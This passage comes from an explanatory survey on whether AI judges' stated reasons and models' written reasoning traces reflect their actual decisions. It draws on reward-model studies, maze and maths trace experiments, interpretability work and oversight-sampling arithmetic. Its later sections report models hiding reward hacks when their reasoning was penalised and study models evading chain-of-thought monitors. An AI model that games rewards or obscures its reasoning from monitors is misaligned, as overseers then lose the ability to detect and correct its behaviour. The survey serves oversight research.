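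Saunders and colleagues found that the discriminator did better than the criticisms when their models summarised texts, by about the same margin in larger models as in smaller ones. The discriminator also did better on 3-SAT, a version of the clause puzzles that SAT solvers work on. The criticisms did better on addition and on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task.

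Neither result is simple to interpret. Criticisms have an advantage because somebody checks them, so a model can offer an uncertain one and the check can reject it if it's wrong. The discriminator's judgments get no such check, but they may be based on clues that aren't flaws. In the summarisation task, the discriminator might have responded to the writing style of a person whose answers were often poor, in which case there was no specific flaw for it to describe.

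These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI's researchers trained their 2022 models to imitate human critiques. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) measured a related gap. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict people's preferences from a judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the answers. On a benchmark where the answer that looks better is actually worse, the verdicts of 50 open models agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while the probes agreed 84.6%.

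Much of the probes' success could have come from length, because always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%. The activations therefore contained information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram do not claim that the judges used this information, and the probes don't show what decided the verdicts.

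Xu's results show the opposite mismatch to the one in summarisation. The fact-checking models could describe the problem when asked, but their verdicts didn't reflect it.

### The right choice for the wrong reason

A reward model scores or compares answers, and developers use its verdicts to train another model. Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing, but developers usually train them only to match people's choices. A model choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models often chose the right answer but gave a flawed critique, whereas they rarely solved a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning.

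Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this by splitting people's explanations of their choices into separate points and counting how many of those points a model also made. For one comparison,

rationale consistency = human reasons that the model matched / all human reasons,

and the researchers averaged this over many comparisons. Each of the model's reasons could match only one human reason, so a single vague complaint couldn't earn credit for several.

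In one example, a user wanted short adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. People preferred answer B and gave four reasons, including that answer A never named the product and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3 gave three of the four reasons and o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". It credited B for claiming to meet the limit and did not count the characters. The best of the 19 models tested had a rationale consistency of only about 40%.

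Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, instead counted how many correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the main point of a reference explanation. They tested several models with and without extended reasoning. On one dataset of human preferences, the shares of correct verdicts with unsound reasons were:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
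| GPT-5 | 20.5% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 29.5% |

Reasoning helped three of the four. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest share on this dataset, 5.6%, but its score isn't independent because it also wrote the reference explanations and graded every model's reasons.

A reward model with unsound reasons can harm the model it trains, even when its verdicts are right. Two of the reward models in the study, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, matched human judgments about equally often (74.7% and 74.1%), but 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues used each one to train another model. The model trained with Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B's got worse even as its reward kept rising. This suggests it had learned to produce superficial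 features that RRM-32B rewarded.

Both papers measure whether a model's reasons resemble good ones, but neither tests whether those reasons decided the verdict. A judge could list all four points about the adverts and still have chosen B because it appeared second.

### Tying the verdict to the reasons

One remedy is to train the judge on its reasons as well as its choices. Wang and colleagues multiplied the two rewards:

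reward = score for the reasons × score for the verdict

The verdict score is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, so the combined reward is zero when the choice is wrong, however good the reasons, and low when the choice is right but the reasons are bad. Training on verdicts alone reduced a model's rationale consistency from 25% to 21%, while the combined reward raised it to 37%. The share of reasons in which the model praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training and fell to almost zero with the combined reward. On creative writing, where the data came from different annotators, the combined reward raised consistency by only about one point, so much of the improvement may not carry over to new kinds of task.

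Lai and colleagues got similar results with a 14-billion-parameter model. Training on verdicts alone raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%, and rewarding sound reasons as well reduced it to 29.2%.

In Wang and colleagues' study, accuracy rose with such training, from 80.3% to 84.6% on average for the larger of their two models, so the training evidently did more than teach the judge to write the reasons its developers like. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the model began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, so good reasons don't automatically produce a matching verdict. Running a cue test before and after training would show whether the judge had also become less sensitive to irrelevant labels.

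Developers can also give a judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria. When a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, it can't favour an answer for coming first or for being longer than its rival. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that their probes had no advantage over the judges' own scores on two tasks of this kind. But asking a judge to fill in a checklist doesn't guarantee that the checklist decides the verdict. Brown and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 work out the requirements of each task, cite evidence for each one and pass the agent only if all of them had support. The expert's false note still overturned 16% of its correct verdicts, down from 18% without these steps.

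Similarly, Xu had the fact-checking models list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. This reduced how often they chose a side on the 150 claims with conflicting evidence, from 44 claims to 27 for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 45 to 33 for Claude Sonnet 5. But in 18 of those 27 cases and 23 of those 33, the model's own list included evidence against the side it chose.

Developers could guarantee that the recorded evidence decides the verdict by having ordinary code calculate the verdict from that evidence. Xu tested a fixed rule that did this with a model's structured record of the evidence. On claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted, the rule's accuracy was 39%, compared with 78% for a panel of models that gave verdicts directly. The rule could not account for which parts of a claim mattered most. In a code search, a similar rule might reject an excellent program for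 failing one trivial criterion, even though the log would give the true reason for the rejection.

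## Do written search traces match the computation inside the model?

Many language models write pages of reasoning before they answer, and part of that text describes options they tried and dropped. If the text matches the model's computation, an overseer can read it to learn which options the model rejected. The match is hard to check in ordinary prose because nobody has a separate record of the options the model considered. Some researchers therefore train small models to imitate a search algorithm, so that a program can check every line. Others look for dropped options in a network's internal activations.

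### Checking a trace against A*

A*, the search algorithm from the section on certificates, explores states in order of g + h, the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost. It keeps states it has found but not explored in an open list, and explored states in a closed list. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) had A* solve mazes of 30 by 30 cells and print a line each time it changed either list. A "create" line adds a cell to the open list, and a "close" line moves it to the closed list. Each line gives the cell's coordinates, followed by g, the number of steps from the start, and h, the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls.

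Suppose a maze has three columns and three rows, numbered from 0 at the bottom left. The start is at (0, 1), the goal is at (2, 1), and there are walls at (1, 1) and (1, 2).

| Trace | What A* does |
|---|---|
| create 0 1 c0 c2, close 0 1 c0 c2 | Explores the start |
| create 0 2 c1 c3, create 0 0 c1 c3 | Finds the cells above and below it |
| close 0 2 c1 c3 | Explores the cell above, which leads nowhere |
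| close 0 0 c1 c3, create 1 0 c2 c2 | Explores the cell below and finds a way on |
| close 1 0 c2 c2, create 2 0 c3 c1 | Continues along the bottom row |
| close 2 0 c3 c1, create 2 1 c4 c0, close 2 1 c4 c0 | Reaches the goal |

The trace does not explicitly mark rejected nodes. A reader can tell that (0, 2) is a dead end only because A* closes it without creating any nodes from it.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained language models on traces like this, each followed by the correct plan. Given a new maze, a model writes its own trace and then a plan. A validator follows the trace line by line, keeps its own open and closed lists, and reports the first error. In the small maze, the errors could look like this:

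| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Parsing error | A line lacks a coordinate |
| Wall exploration | The model creates (1, 1) |
| Invalid neighbour | It creates (2, 2) straight after closing the start |
| Already closed | It closes the start twice |
| Not in open list | It closes (2, 0) without having created it |
| Trace–plan mismatch | The trace follows the bottom row, but the plan begins by going up |
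| Goal not reached | The trace ends before the model closes (2, 1) |

None of these checks compares the totals of g and h, so a trace can pass even if the model explored cells in an order that A* never would. A* usually leaves a cell unexplored because other cells had lower totals. The validator can confirm that each step was legal, but not that the model left a cell unexplored for that reason.

### Correct plans after invalid traces

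The two main models each had about 380 million parameters and were trained on 500,000 examples. The maze model, trained on mazes without loops, solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of its correct plans had valid traces. The cave model, trained on more open layouts with loops, solved 56.2% of new caves, and 81.1% of its correct plans had valid traces.

Validity fell much further on harder problems. The researchers trained another model on 50,000 mazes for which A* produces between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, then tested it inside and outside that range.

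| Length of A*'s trace, in tokens | Correct plans | Correct plans that had a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model picked up the algorithm's style without its mechanism. The figures also allow a milder reading, because one illegal line makes a whole trace invalid. A line takes about five tokens, so a trace of 4,000 tokens has about 800 lines. If each line is right with probability p, independently of the others, then p⁸⁰⁰ = 0.518 gives p ≈ 0.9992. A model that makes one mistake in every 1,200 lines or so would therefore produce the figure in the bottom row. (That row also rests on only 81 correct plans, from 500 mazes.)

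Across five kinds of test maze, 8.2% of the maze model's answers contained a legal search followed by a plan that differed from the one the search had found. These plans must have come at least partly from something other than the trace.

The length of a trace can also mislead a reader, because a long trace doesn't show that the model considered many real options. On mazes like those in its training data, the maze model wrote longer traces when A* needed longer ones, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On caves, the correlation was 0.02. Given 100 trivial problems in open space, the model solved five, and on many of the others it kept writing until it reached its length limit.

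### Training on another maze's trace

The researchers then shuffled the traces, so each training example paired a maze and its correct plan with a search through an unrelated maze. Models trained on this data never wrote a valid trace, but they solved 83.3% of loop-free mazes, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for one trained on plans alone. On caves, the figures were 89.1% with unrelated traces and 56.2% with correct ones. Correct traces did better in only one of ten comparisons, by 1.4 percentage points.

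It is unclear why irrelevant text helps so much. Extra tokens give a network more computation before it produces a plan. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the tokens may also work like an addition to the prompt, which can make the right answer more likely even if the text means nothing to a person. As they shuffled a larger share of the traces, accuracy fell and then recovered, so using a consistent kind of trace may matter more than using correct traces.

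Further reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can verify, raised accuracy in both families. The maze model's traces stayed valid. The cave model's accuracy on caves rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Answers with both a correct plan and a valid trace therefore fell from 46% to 39% of the total, so all of the improvement came from correct plans with invalid traces.

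These experiments show that a model can write out a search and then give the right answer without the search having produced it. They don't show that the model trained on correct traces ignores what it writes, because those traces give it something useful to rely on, while training on unrelated traces teaches a model to disregard their content. A more direct test would change one line halfway through a trace, for example by closing off the route the model is following, and check whether the plan changes to match.

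They are also small models that do one task, and the team's own experiment with a larger model gave a different result. Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, had learned from general text before the researchers trained it on mazes. It did better with correct traces than with unrelated ones on all five kinds of maze, so the content of the traces did matter for this model. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 99.3% with correct traces, 78.2% with plans alone and 76.6% with unrelated traces, and every correct plan from the model trained on correct traces had a valid trace. On one kind of cave, however, training on plans alone worked best, and only about a third of the correct plans had valid traces.

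### School maths with checkable working

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about mathematics in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. The two papers share some authors. Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems and records which quantities each step should use.

A trace can reach the right answer through a step that makes no sense. In one problem, there are 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ, and the task is to find the number of organs in each manatee. The correct step adds the glands to the other organs. A trace that adds the number of manatees to the other organs gets the same total, because there are also 21 manatees, but the checker rejects it for using the wrong quantity.

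The team trained a model with 124 million parameters on correct solutions of up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers had invalid traces. This rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, where 750 of 2,376 correct answers had an invalid trace. The checker could not parse 352 of the 750. In another 377, the only faults it reported were steps that used the wrong inputs. The arithmetic was right, so an overseer could find these faults only by comparing the trace with the original problem.

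Unrelated traces were much less useful here than in the mazes. Within the training range, a model trained on them answered 81.7% of problems correctly, compared with 87.6% for a model trained without traces. On problems with 20 operations, the model trained on unrelated traces scored 16.5%, about what it would get by always answering zero, while the model trained on correct traces scored 83.3%.

The traces helped even when they were partly unreadable. The researchers scrambled the words in the first part of each training trace. With about 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for the model trained without traces. None of the traces written by the model trained on scrambled text passed the checker. The scrambled text evidently carried something useful in a form that a person could not follow.

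The problems mention quantities that the question doesn't need, and models trained on the shortest solutions almost always leave them out of their traces. Earlier researchers took this as evidence that the models plan which quantities to compute. In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity, which made some steps of the original solution unnecessary. At 20 operations, the share of correct answers that included an unnecessary quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in a version with more distractions it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities were steps toward answering the original question.

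Most answers still had no extra steps, so the model adapted to the new question. But when researchers trained models on solutions that computed every quantity, the models also computed most of the unnecessary ones. An option may therefore be missing from a trace because the model rejected it, or because its training data lacked such steps.

### Does the text affect what large models answer?

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue from results like these that people should stop treating a model's working as a record of its thoughts. One of their examples is the "aha" that DeepSeek's R1 model sometimes writes in the middle of a solution. A person might say this after a sudden realisation, but they argue that for the model, the only difference at the next step is one more token in its context.

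That is true of the model's input, but the computation that produced the "aha" may still have detected something, and the token can influence everything that follows. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that written working improves results, but they dispute the belief that a reader can understand how.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) also supports the view that written reasoning in larger models often affects the answer. The study restarted a reasoning model's solutions to mathematics problems many times from the same point, and compared the final answers when the model wrote a particular sentence with those when it wrote a different one. Sentences that set out a plan or turned back from an earlier approach tended to have the most influence. A sentence that turns back is a written rejection, so at least some written rejections change what the model does next.

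Task difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) gave models hidden tasks that were too hard to do without written working. The models had to put the relevant reasoning in the text, where a monitor could find it, unless they had substantial help in disguising it. Similarly, in the school maths experiment, models that wrote irrelevant traces solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but failed on most of the long ones. A model's written reason for rejecting an option may therefore play no part in the decision, unless the model needed to write to reach it, in which case some of the computation has to happen in the text.

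Even then, the text may not describe that computation accurately. The scrambled solutions helped the maths model, but a reader could not have learned from them which quantities it was using.

### A token for abandoning an attempt

Instead of reading the text a model writes, researchers can study how it rejects a step internally. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this with very small models, the largest of which had one layer and about 1.9 million parameters. Each model writes a path between two nodes of a fixed network of one-way links. It never sees a map, so it must learn the links from examples. Half of the training examples are correct paths. Each of the others starts correctly, takes a step along a link that doesn't exist, and ends with an abort token. On these incorrect paths, training corrects only the model's prediction of the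 abort token, so the model learns to flag bad steps without learning to take them.

To recognise a bad step, the model has to consider the previous node and the current one together. Suppose there are links from A to C and from B to D, but none from A to D or from B to C. Suppose also that the model scores a step by adding a number for the previous node, f, to a number for the current node, g. The scores of the two real links then add up to

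f(A) + g(C) + f(B) + g(D),

and the scores of the two missing links add up to exactly the same total. No threshold can therefore put both real links on one side and both missing links on the other.

A network can solve this with a lookup. Attention, which copies information from earlier positions in the text, fetches the list of links that leave the previous node. The feed-forward part of the network, which processes each position separately, then checks whether the current node is on the list. For each node v, it can compute

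max(0, [the current node is v] + [a link runs from the previous node to v] − 1),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The result is 1 only when both are true. Feng and colleagues prove that a single layer is enough to do this and choose the next node as well.

Their trained models seem to work in much the same way. In the larger models, the previous node received 0.88 times as much attention as the average of the other nodes along the path when training included no abort examples, and 2.52 times as much when it did. The researchers then gave the models paths that ended in a bad step and interfered with the computation:

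| Change | Average probability of aborting |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Block attention to the previous node in the main attention head | 8.9% |
| Block it in both attention heads | 0.8% |
| Replace the previous node so that the last step is legal | 0.1% |
| Remove the feed-forward output | 0.0% |

Blocking attention to the target instead left the probability at 91.1%, so general damage to attention doesn't explain the effect. This is better evidence than any of the written reasons because it links the rejection to the information that caused it.

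When the larger models wrote their own paths, 94% to 99% of their aborts were justified, meaning that no continuation could have produced a valid path. But the models don't always make justified aborts for the reason the researchers taught them. The table covers only test cases in which the current node could still reach the target. In the other 82%, the current node could not reach the target, and the models still aborted with an average probability of 72% after the researchers made the last step legal.

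The models had apparently also learned to abort at dead ends, although nobody had labelled any. This may be because about 37% of the abort examples in the data for graphs of this size happened to end at a node that could not reach the target. An overseer who took the abort token to mean "the last step was illegal" would therefore sometimes be wrong about the reason for a correct rejection.

A model with high precision can also miss most errors. Feng and colleagues added a program that restarts the model whenever it aborts. On the graphs, this raised the share of valid paths from 95.0–98.3% to 98.9–99.7%. In a separate test on mazes, it reduced the share of returned answers that crossed walls from 22.5% to 13.7%, but more than a fifth of answers still ended in the wrong place, which the abort token did not detect.

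### Routes that a Sokoban network drops

Feng's models learned to reject steps by training on examples of bad ones. Some game-playing networks have learned to drop options without such examples. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by trial and error, with no explicit model of how the game works. They trained probes to predict, from the activations at each square, which way the network would later push a box off that square. Together, the predictions map the network's current plan. On some levels, the map first shows a direct route that can't work, then a longer one that does.

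The evidence for these dropped routes comes only from decoding. Bush and colleagues did intervene on plans, but they added their own rejection. On levels with a short route and a long one, they added the activation pattern for "never" along the short route and a pattern that pointed down the long one. When the patterns were for the player's path, the network took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. For a box's path the figure was between 56% and 81%, while random patterns averaged at most 34%. So marking a route "never" does make the network avoid it, but this doesn't show why the network dropped routes without intervention.

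Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found what causes a similar network to drop blocked routes. The network keeps separate grids of numbers for each direction of movement, and a high number on a square means a box there will move in that direction. It extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, the number at the wall becomes negative. The connections that extended the route then carry the negative value back along it, erasing it square by square until an alternative can take over.

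The researchers tested this by making the negative numbers at walls positive. On one puzzle level, the network then kept the bad route and planned to push a box straight through the wall. In a test using 512 levels, the same change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for distant moves and 48.9% for imminent ones, where a second mechanism also removes routes. Researchers have therefore decoded the discarded route in this network and shown by intervention what discards it.

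The second mechanism makes competing routes suppress each other until one remains, usually the shorter one because it connects sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one because that route reached the target with a stronger signal. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter. The rationale "I rejected that route because it was longer" would therefore fit most of the network's choices but give the wrong reason for them.

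### Chess moves that a network finds and then overrides

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose neural network suggests moves for a tree search to examine. The version that researchers usually study has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that the network looks ahead even without the tree search. When it solves a puzzle, its activations contain information about the move it will make after the opponent's reply, and disrupting that information makes it less likely to choose the right first move.

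Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the chess network would output if it stopped after each layer. On many puzzles, it would have output the winning move after a middle layer, but its final move was different. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met similar criteria. Nearly half of the forgotten solutions led to checkmate.

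The look-ahead still worked on these puzzles. The activations represented the later moves of the winning line, and interfering with these activations still reduced the probability the network gave to the right move. But the last layers increasingly favoured safe play. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that avoids immediate threats and captures. Steering the network away from this preference recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

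The interventions therefore support both claims, that the network computed the right move and that a bias towards cautious play overrode it. The evidence for the second claim is less specific, because 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and almost any push towards aggressive play might recover some of them. An overseer could have spotted the problem without an explanation, because in 97.0% of these puzzles the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the discarded move than after the chosen one.

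### A rhyme that did not make it into the poem

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its activations represented two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The model wrote a line that ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of that word, it wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

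The intervention shows that the planned word shaped the line and that "habit" was available as a replacement. But it acted on the planned word, so it doesn't explain why the model chose that word over "habit". Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt examined, whereas their account of the Sokoban network comes from its weights and applies to every level.

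## How could an overseer use rejection reasons in practice?

A large search can reject 10,000 candidates. At a minute each, an overseer would need about 167 hours to read every recorded reason, but only five hours to read a random sample of 300. Whether the sample is enough depends on what the overseer wants to find.

### Common errors and single errors

If 1% of the reasons are false, an overseer who reads a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false reason (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), assuming they recognise every false reason they read. If they notice only half, the chance falls to 78%, and they would have to read about 600 to get back to 95%. If a sample of 300 contains no false reasons, the true rate is probably below 1%, but a set of 10,000 reasons could still include nearly 100 false ones.

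Now suppose only one rejection matters, because the search discarded a candidate much better than the one it returned. The same sample has a 3% chance of including that rejection, and the overseer would have to read 9,500 reasons to raise the chance to 95%. Random sampling therefore works well for learning about general patterns, such as how often a system gives false reasons, but very poorly for finding one bad decision.

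One obvious place for the overseer to look for that decision is among the candidates that nearly won. If the noise in the evaluator's scores has a standard deviation of 5 points, the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 7. If nothing else is known about the candidates, one that finished 7 points behind the winner has roughly a one-in-six chance of being better than the winner, and one that finished 21 points behind has about a one-in-a-thousand chance.

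Suppose the overseer reads the 200 rejected candidates that came closest to being chosen, plus 100 picked at random from the other 9,800. If there is a 50% chance that the mistaken rejection is among the 200 near-winners, this sample has about a 50% chance of including it, compared with 3% for a purely random sample of the same size. Targeting near-winners helps whenever they are more likely than the average rejection to be mistakes. But only the 100 random picks provide evidence about the other 9,800, and even if all 100 were rejected correctly, the error rate among those 9,800 could still be as high as 3%.

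When the evaluator itself is at fault, an overseer can find the error by examining rejections near the top of the search tree, where each one removes the most plans. Reviewing only near-winners would miss an error like the delivery planner's faulty formula, which made mountain routes look ten times longer than they were, so none of them came close to winning. With ten options at each of ten steps, a rejection at the first step eliminates a billion plans, while a rejection at the last step eliminates one. There are also few early rejections to read. For each one, the overseer can check what information the system had when it dropped the branch. The overseer can also continue the search from that branch for a while, using the kind of replay tool that already exists for program evolution.

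### Comparing answers where they diverge

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a method that focuses on the points where lines of reasoning split. It is for systems in which several language models answer the same question and a majority vote decides. Voting works badly when models share a mistake, because their wrong answer can outvote the correct one.

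AgentAuditor cuts each model's written solution into short steps. It merges steps with similar meanings, so solutions that begin alike share a trunk and branch where they start to differ. At each split, another language model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It chooses a branch by checking facts, logic, assumptions and whether the steps meet the question's conditions, then moves on to the next split. Because one wrong choice near the top would discard the right answer, the method can keep more than one branch and compare those that remain at the end.

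In one example, the models had to work out quantities of pizza. The auditor rejected one branch for mixing up figures for pizzas of different sizes, and another for counting a person called Kate who was not in the question. A person could check either objection in a few seconds by reading the question.

Yang and colleagues tested the method with small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on four sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions and four ways of organising the models. On average, it was 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting and about 3.7 points more accurate than a language-model judge that read the complete solutions. It used 45% fewer tokens than the judge because it read only the parts around each split.

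The improvement was largest when the majority was wrong but at least one model was right:

| Method | School maths, majority wrong | School maths, majority right | Competition maths, majority wrong | Competition maths, majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Judge reading full solutions | 6.7% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| Model solving the problem again | 34.7% | 76.9% | 3.6% | 75.0% |
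| AgentAuditor | 65.4% | 97.3% | 81.8% | 91.7% |

The majority vote's scores follow from how the researchers defined the groups. On school maths, AgentAuditor overturned about 3% of correct majorities and picked the right answer in about 65% of cases where only a minority had it. It therefore beats the majority vote if there are more than about four such cases for every hundred questions the majority gets right. The competition figures for wrong majorities may come from as few as 55 questions, so AgentAuditor's 9-point lead over the judge there could be due to chance.

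The method helped stronger models less. On school maths, it beat voting by 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also can't help if every model makes the same mistake, because no branch then contains the right answer.

An ordinary language model can serve as the auditor without further training. But Yang and colleagues worried that it would favour whichever branch more models had taken, so they also developed a way to train it on splits where they knew which branch led to the right answer. They varied how many models supported each branch so that popularity didn't indicate which one was right.

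These experiments measure accuracy and cost. They suggest that the text around a split contains useful evidence about which answer is right, but they don't test whether that text reflects how the models reached their answers, or whether the auditor's objections decided its choices. AgentAuditor builds the tree from finished solutions, so a split is not necessarily a point where any model considered both options.

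### What a rejection record should contain

An overseer can look closely at a rejection only if the system kept enough information about it. Each part of a record supports different checks:

| Part of the record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The full candidate | Whether the stated defect exists, and how the candidate does on new tests |
| The selection rule and its inputs | Whether the system chose in the way its developers claim, and whether it used information it shouldn't have, such as test scores |
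| The score | Whether the candidate really lost, by how much, and whether the evaluator gives the same score again |
| Any decision-time reason, with the time it was written | Whether the reason came before the decision, and whether it matches later explanations |
| Enough state to rerun the choice | Whether the system would make the same choice again, and which changes would reverse it |

For the sorting program C, the existing log holds a running time, the test results and the word "fragile". An overseer could use this to refute the later claim that C was slower than D, but to find out why the model dropped C, they would also need the source code of both programs, the exact prompt, the order in which the model read the programs, and the model's version and settings.

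With those, an auditor could repeat the choice 20 times to see how consistently the model rejects C, which a single logged decision can't show. If the model rejected C every time, something about the comparison consistently counted against C, and the auditor could swap the order of the programs or repair C to find out what. If it rejected C only 11 times, the decision was close to random, and even a sensible reason would not explain much of it.

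To test a rule such as "the model picked the better program", an auditor needs to know which alternatives the model saw and what labels they carried. A record that kept only the programs' text wouldn't show whether a judge had favoured a newer date or a more educated author.

The program that runs the search should write the record, because a model that summarises its own run can leave things out. The program should also number every candidate when it is created, including those that crash, so that a gap in the numbers reveals a missing record. With the full set of records, an overseer can also audit claims about the whole search, as in the work on AI scientists.

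However, nobody can rerun a choice after a company retires the model that made it. The auditor can still test the candidates, so their full code is probably the most important thing to keep. A reason is close to worthless without its candidate, because the auditor can't tell whether the reason is true.

### Penalising what a model writes

Once overseers act on written reasons, developers may be tempted to train models to write better ones. This training could improve the reasons without improving the decisions.

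Google reported an unplanned example in October 2026. During reinforcement learning, a model may discover reward hacks, which exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for such hacks was applied by accident to a model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the hack went unmentioned in 11.2% of cases where the model used one at the start of training, and in 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.

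If those features track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased.

The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the reward was no longer based on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty a likely cause, since a general effect of training would have appeared in both runs. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

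In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had found the same pattern in a deliberate experiment. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to keep cheating without writing about them.

Penalising a judge for the reasons it gives could make its pruning rationales misleading. Suppose a developer penalises a judge whenever it writes that it dropped a program because of the author's job title. The judge can avoid the penalty by ignoring job titles, or by still using them but citing readability instead. The second option is a smaller change, and the reward doesn't discourage it.

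Training can also encourage disclosure. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25*, a summary of research from 2025, describes a method that teaches models to admit in their reasoning when they exploit a flaw in the scoring. It cut undetected cases from 88% to 6%. Google's accidental penalty, by contrast, discouraged disclosure.

Leaving the reasons out of the reward is safer than penalising them, but they may still become inaccurate. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) argues from an analysis of incentives that rewards can favour motivated reasoning even when they don't score the reasoning directly. The maze experiments are consistent with this: reinforcement learning on answers alone made the cave model's traces less reliable.

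### Rewarding criticism that a test can check

A reason is easier to reward safely when it includes a testable prediction. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* to train a model to build interactive web pages. The model has three roles: as generator it writes a page, as critic it looks for faults, and as refiner it uses the criticism to rewrite the page.

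Each task lists what the page must do, and a program tests the page in a real browser. The critic sees the requirements and the page's code but not the test results. For each requirement, it has to predict whether the page meets it and suggest a repair if not. The researchers then compare the predictions with the tests:

D = (share of failed requirements it identified) + (share of satisfied requirements it identified) − 1

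Suppose a page meets three requirements and fails two. A critic that marks all five as failed catches every failure but recognizes none of the successes, so it scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A critic that catches one failure and correctly passes the three requirements that were met scores 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. A critic therefore can't score well by marking everything as failed, which matters for any system whose job is to justify rejections.

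A correct diagnosis may still be useless for fixing the page, so there is a second measure:

H = (average score of the pages rewritten using the criticism) − (score of the original page)

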